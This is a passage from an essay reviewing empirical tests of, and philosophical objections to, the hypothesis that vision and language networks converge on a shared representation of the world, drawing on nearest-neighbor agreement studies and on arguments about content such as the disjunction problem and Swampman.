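In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) objected that the neighborhoods in these experiments are not very local, since ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest one percent. In so small a collection, the closest picture to one of a car may show some other vehicle, and the closest caption may describe that same vehicle only because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the vision network's nearest neighbor might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car, so the two neighbors would no longer match even though both are sensible.

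Koepke and colleagues kept the original pictures and captions but searched for their neighbors in larger collections. With ten neighbors, the score for the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. With one neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Even 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level for a collection that large, so these results don't undermine the second premise. They do count against the idea that the networks are approaching the same representation, because identical representations would have the same neighbors in a collection of any size. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the fall.

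If neighbors are always the nearest one percent of the collection, the agreement between pictures and text stays about the same as the collection grows. On this view, the local agreement that remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues is about broad categories.

The trend toward greater agreement in more capable models was also less certain than it had seemed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them stronger than Llama-3-70B, the strongest in the 2024 study. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 leveled off. On two measures of language ability from the 2024 study, the trend partly continued.

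Next they examined what pictures and text do share, using ImageNet photographs and detailed computer-written captions. They took the agreement between two vision networks as a ceiling. By CKA, which mostly reflects a few dominant directions, image and text networks reached 83 to 92 percent of that ceiling. By RSA, which compares the whole ordering of distances, they reached 51 to 58 percent. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to a length somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

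Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but organize the details differently. They suggest that vision and language models have overlapping *Umwelten*, using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the perceptual world of a particular kind of animal. But in one comparison, limited to photographs within the same class, image and text networks reached 77 to 85 percent of the ceiling by RSA, which suggests that they also agree on much of the detail.

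### Better captions

Part of the disagreement may come from the test material. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with the vision network DINOv3, using different sets of captions. They measured agreement by mutual nearest neighbors and capability by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation between agreement and capability |
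|---|---|
| CC3M: short, computer-written | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia: short and often noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI: careful human descriptions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| DOCCI: full length | 0.66 |

The 2024 study used the Wikipedia captions. Careful descriptions gave a clearer trend even when drastically shortened, so Herbst and colleagues attribute the weak trend on the other sets to the quality of the captions, not their length. But 21 models can show a positive correlation even if the strongest of them level off. The experiments also used ten neighbors out of 1,024, which leaves open the objection that such neighborhoods are coarse.

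On the Wikipedia captions, the agreement appeared mainly in the networks' later layers and peaked at 0.143. About 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of it, although the language models' layers had between 1,536 and 5,120, so most directions in the language models' spaces contribute little to the agreement.

With better captions, the scores of separately trained image and text networks rose above 0.3. This was higher than the score for the two halves of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, but well below the 0.5 or so for two vision networks or two language models. The comparison with CLIP shows that networks can agree without training on matched pictures and captions, but not whether they agree because of the world or because of the people who made both kinds of data.

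### Data, people and objectives

The third premise is the hardest to test because the world affects networks only through data, so shared data and a shared world are not separate explanations for agreement. If two networks agree because their data have the same patterns, we still have to ask where those patterns came from.

Some patterns in training data come from the things themselves, and others come from how people record them. Dogs and leashes appear together in photographs because dogs wear leashes, but photographs also over-represent dogs on walks, because that is when people take out their cameras. Similarly, people rarely write that a sheep is white but often mention that one is black. Two language models that learned from such texts may agree closely about sheep and both misrepresent their color.

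Ramidi and Scharp describe how far this human selection goes. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths people can see, usually from about eye height, and image compression discards details people tend not to notice. Sound recordings cover the range of human hearing. All of this data comes from one planet, with its particular gravity, light and air. An intelligence from somewhere else might arrange its experience differently.

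The people who build networks may also cause them to agree. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push networks toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs that suit the available hardware also have an advantage, whatever the world is like.

Several studies have varied one of these factors:

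- **Objective:** Ramidi and Scharp cite a comparison by Luo and colleagues in which vision networks that learned without labels agreed better with word vectors than those that learned from labels. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed less with language models after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.
- **Amount of data:** Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly as sampling error would, so that a word four times as common has about half as much.
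- **Training itself:** Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 trained vision and language networks with untrained ones.

The result about word frequency fits the idea that both networks are estimating the same thing and get closer to it with more data. But that thing might be how people use a word in English rather than what the word stands for, and an experiment with words alone cannot distinguish the two.

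Shang and colleagues wrote in defense of the Platonic hypothesis. They argue that researchers have looked for agreement in the wrong place, namely in which items are close together. They rotate one network's space onto another's and then ask whether the step from one item to another points in the same direction in both. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two networks' vectors for item i after the rotation, the measure is

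cos( aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ )

They fitted the rotation on some items and tested it on others. The table gives the average agreement for the centers of classes such as dogs and cats, with the plain cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ for comparison:

| Networks | Same position | Same direction between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision networks | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.25 | 0.49 |

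Part of the difference between the columns may come from a constant offset in each network's vectors, which affects the positions but cancels when we subtract one vector from another. CKA also removes such offsets by centering the activations before comparing them.

The comparison with untrained networks is more informative. For individual pictures and captions, the directions hardly agreed when the networks had random weights, so their design cannot explain the agreement among trained networks. However, the trained vision and language networks agreed 0.19 less about individual items than about classes. Averaging over a class removes much of the detail on which Koepke and colleagues found disagreement.

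Shang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a network for a new task preserved agreement in position but reduced it in direction. Training a network to reproduce the relations among another network's representations did the opposite. So whether two networks count as converging can depend on both the training objective and the measure of agreement. And since all the trained networks learned from human-made material, the experiments don't show whether their agreement comes from the world or from how people recorded it.

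The evidence that comes closest to showing a common world uses something other than human texts and photographs on at least one side of the comparison. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Kumar and colleagues of thousands of smells, in which chemically similar molecules tended to get similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only the molecules' chemical features could predict the category of description with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. People chose the descriptions, but the molecules' chemistry does not depend on how people describe them. Another study found that human brain activity and recordings from monkeys' brains arranged 92 pictures of objects in related ways. The monkeys' responses do not depend on human language, but monkeys have much the same visual system as we do, and people selected the pictures.

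The two studies make it plausible that some patterns in human descriptions come from the things described, although neither study compares two artificial networks. The third premise depends on this link between descriptions and things.

### Five claims about shared structure

Even if all three premises were true, it would not be clear what "tracking the same reality" means. Ramidi and Scharp separate five theses that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

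| Thesis | What it claims | Ramidi and Scharp's position |
|---|---|---|
| Representational Alignment | Representations of different languages, pictures and sounds share a structure | Defend it |
| Convergent Alignment | The shared structure is growing | Take no stand |
| Alignment Accuracy | The shared structure represents the world accurately | Take no stand |
| Increasing Accuracy | It is becoming more accurate | Take no stand |
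| Platonic Representation | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Reject it |

The other four theses all depend on the first, and the fourth and fifth also depend on the third. A score for shared neighbors bears directly on the first thesis, and a trend in such scores bears directly on the second. Neither compares a network with the world, so the last three theses need another kind of evidence.

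Success at tasks could provide some evidence of a common world. Huh and colleagues found that language models that agreed more with vision networks were also better at commonsense reasoning and mathematics. In the newer models, Herbst and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.73) between agreement and scores on a science test, using the DOCCI captions, but no significant correlation for mathematics. This makes sense if language models that agree more with vision networks also know more about things that can be seen. A network that answers science questions correctly must have got something right about the world, but not necessarily through the structure it shares with vision networks.

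The argument from dragons challenges the inference from shared structure to accuracy or anything stronger. Ramidi and Scharp expect networks to represent pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents and monsters, just as the words lie near each other in English and Portuguese. If so, the networks' representations of dragons match much as their representations of lizards do, although only lizards exist, so agreement about something is not evidence that it exists.

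A defender can reply that the agreement about dragons still has a cause in the world. Stories travel between languages, translators match the words, and painters have read the stories. Dragons also share wings, scales and claws with real animals. This reply preserves the inference to a common cause, but the cause is a tradition of storytelling, not a dragon. We have to investigate separately which kind of cause produced a given shared structure.

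Ramidi and Scharp also argue that words about real things may not describe anything fundamental. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled, so "hot" in this sense describes our reaction as much as the water. A temperature of 10°C may seem twice as hot as 5°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 41, so the ratio depends on the scale. Networks could agree perfectly about such descriptions without having found the basic structure of anything.

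These are good objections to the fifth thesis, but Huh and colleagues may not need that thesis. They allow "events" to be mere labels for observations, and so suggest that the Platonic reality could be the joint distribution of those labels, with no underlying true state of the world. On that reading, the hypothesis is much weaker than its name implies.

### What covariation leaves open

Landau and Keren object to inferring what networks' states are about from the networks' agreement. They cite Fodor's disjunction problem, which he illustrated with a horse in the fog. There are also many steps between a dog and the network state it causes, including the light the dog reflects and the image that light forms. Knowing when the state occurs does not tell us which of these it is about.

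Agreement with a second network doesn't show that the first is right, because similarity measures count agreement the same way whether both networks are right or both are wrong. Suppose a vision network and a language model both treat a horse in fog as a dog, the second because the person who wrote the caption made the same mistake. The horse then has dogs as its neighbors in both networks, which raises the score for shared neighbors. If only one network recognized the horse, the score would be lower.

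Gröger and colleagues proved that two unrelated sets of activations get higher similarity scores when they have more dimensions. Landau and Keren see a practical version of the disjunction problem in this work, but they describe the result differently. In their account, larger networks have more accidental correlations between their activations and the properties they might represent, so it becomes less clear which activations contribute to content. Using more inputs, or comparing the scores with those from shuffled pairs, would correct for the inflated similarity that Gröger and colleagues identified. The disjunction problem would remain even with unlimited data, because the correlations it involves are real.

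Many philosophers respond to the problem by tying content to function. Millikan, for example, makes content depend on a history of successful use. Davidson's Swampman story challenges such theories. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person, with the same internal organization but no history. On a strictly historical theory, Swampman's states are not about anything.

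A network could also arise by chance. If a random number generator produced exactly the weights of a trained network, the two networks would agree on every input. On a strictly historical theory, only the trained network's representations would have content. Shea holds that a newly created Swampman also lacks settled content but can acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results. On either view, two networks can agree perfectly without sharing content.

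Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying which later parts of a network use its activations, for which task, and how the activations contribute to success and failure. This is close to Harding's conditions of use and misrepresentation, and researchers have to do this work separately for each network.

### Replies on behalf of the hypothesis

Landau and Keren themselves describe a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge toward a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Someone who accepts only this reading doesn't need to say whether a state is about the dog, the light or the fur, since a statistical model can include all three and the relations among them. Landau and Keren don't object to this reading, but they think the appeal to convergent realism makes the stronger one hard to avoid.

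The modest reading avoids the disjunction problem, but it must also fit the measurements. It predicts that networks agree to the extent that their observations carry the same information, which is how Huh and colleagues suggested refining their hypothesis. The increase in agreement from better captions supports this prediction. However, longer captions eventually stop helping, which counts against it unless the remaining gap comes from information that no caption conveys or from limits of the networks.

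The computer scientist Anders Søgaard offers a reason why a language model's space would resemble the world. Ramidi and Scharp quote his example of someone describing a hiking trip, who is likely to use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping". Words that occur together tend to stand for things that occur together in our experience, and a language model places such words near each other. This adds a causal explanation to the formal argument about co-occurrence: things shape people's experience, which in turn shapes what they write.

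Ramidi and Scharp adopt this explanation and extend it to pictures and sounds. In their example, two people look at the same dog, and one photographs it while the other describes it. The dog helped cause both the photograph and the description, much as in Davidson's triangulation. When many people do this with many things, the patterns in photographs come to resemble the patterns in texts, and so do the representations of networks that learn from them.

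This account can also explain words like "dragon" and "if". According to Ramidi and Scharp, a word doesn't have to stand for anything itself, as long as it belongs to a system people created while dealing with the world. "Dragon" lies near "serpent" because people who tell stories about dragons use what they know about serpents.

But in Søgaard's explanation, networks learn about the world through human experience, so the common cause it most directly supports is the world as people experience and record it. If people everywhere overlooked some feature of the world or saw a pattern that was not there, networks trained on their photographs and texts would make the same mistake, and no one could detect it from the networks' agreement without another source of data.

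Researchers could find out how much the human step contributes by leaving it out. Ramidi and Scharp suggest building a simulated world whose basic features the researchers know, generating pictures, sounds and descriptions from it, and testing whether separately trained networks recover those features. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports a related experiment on world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. It found evidence that models of the same environment converge, within limits set by their architecture.

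In such an experiment, researchers know that the networks share an environment, so they can compare the networks with the environment as well as with each other. They could also change the environment while keeping the networks' designs and objectives the same. If two networks agreed just as well after learning from different environments, a shared environment would not explain their agreement. Nobody can run this test on networks that learned from the internet, because there is no internet from a different world to train on.
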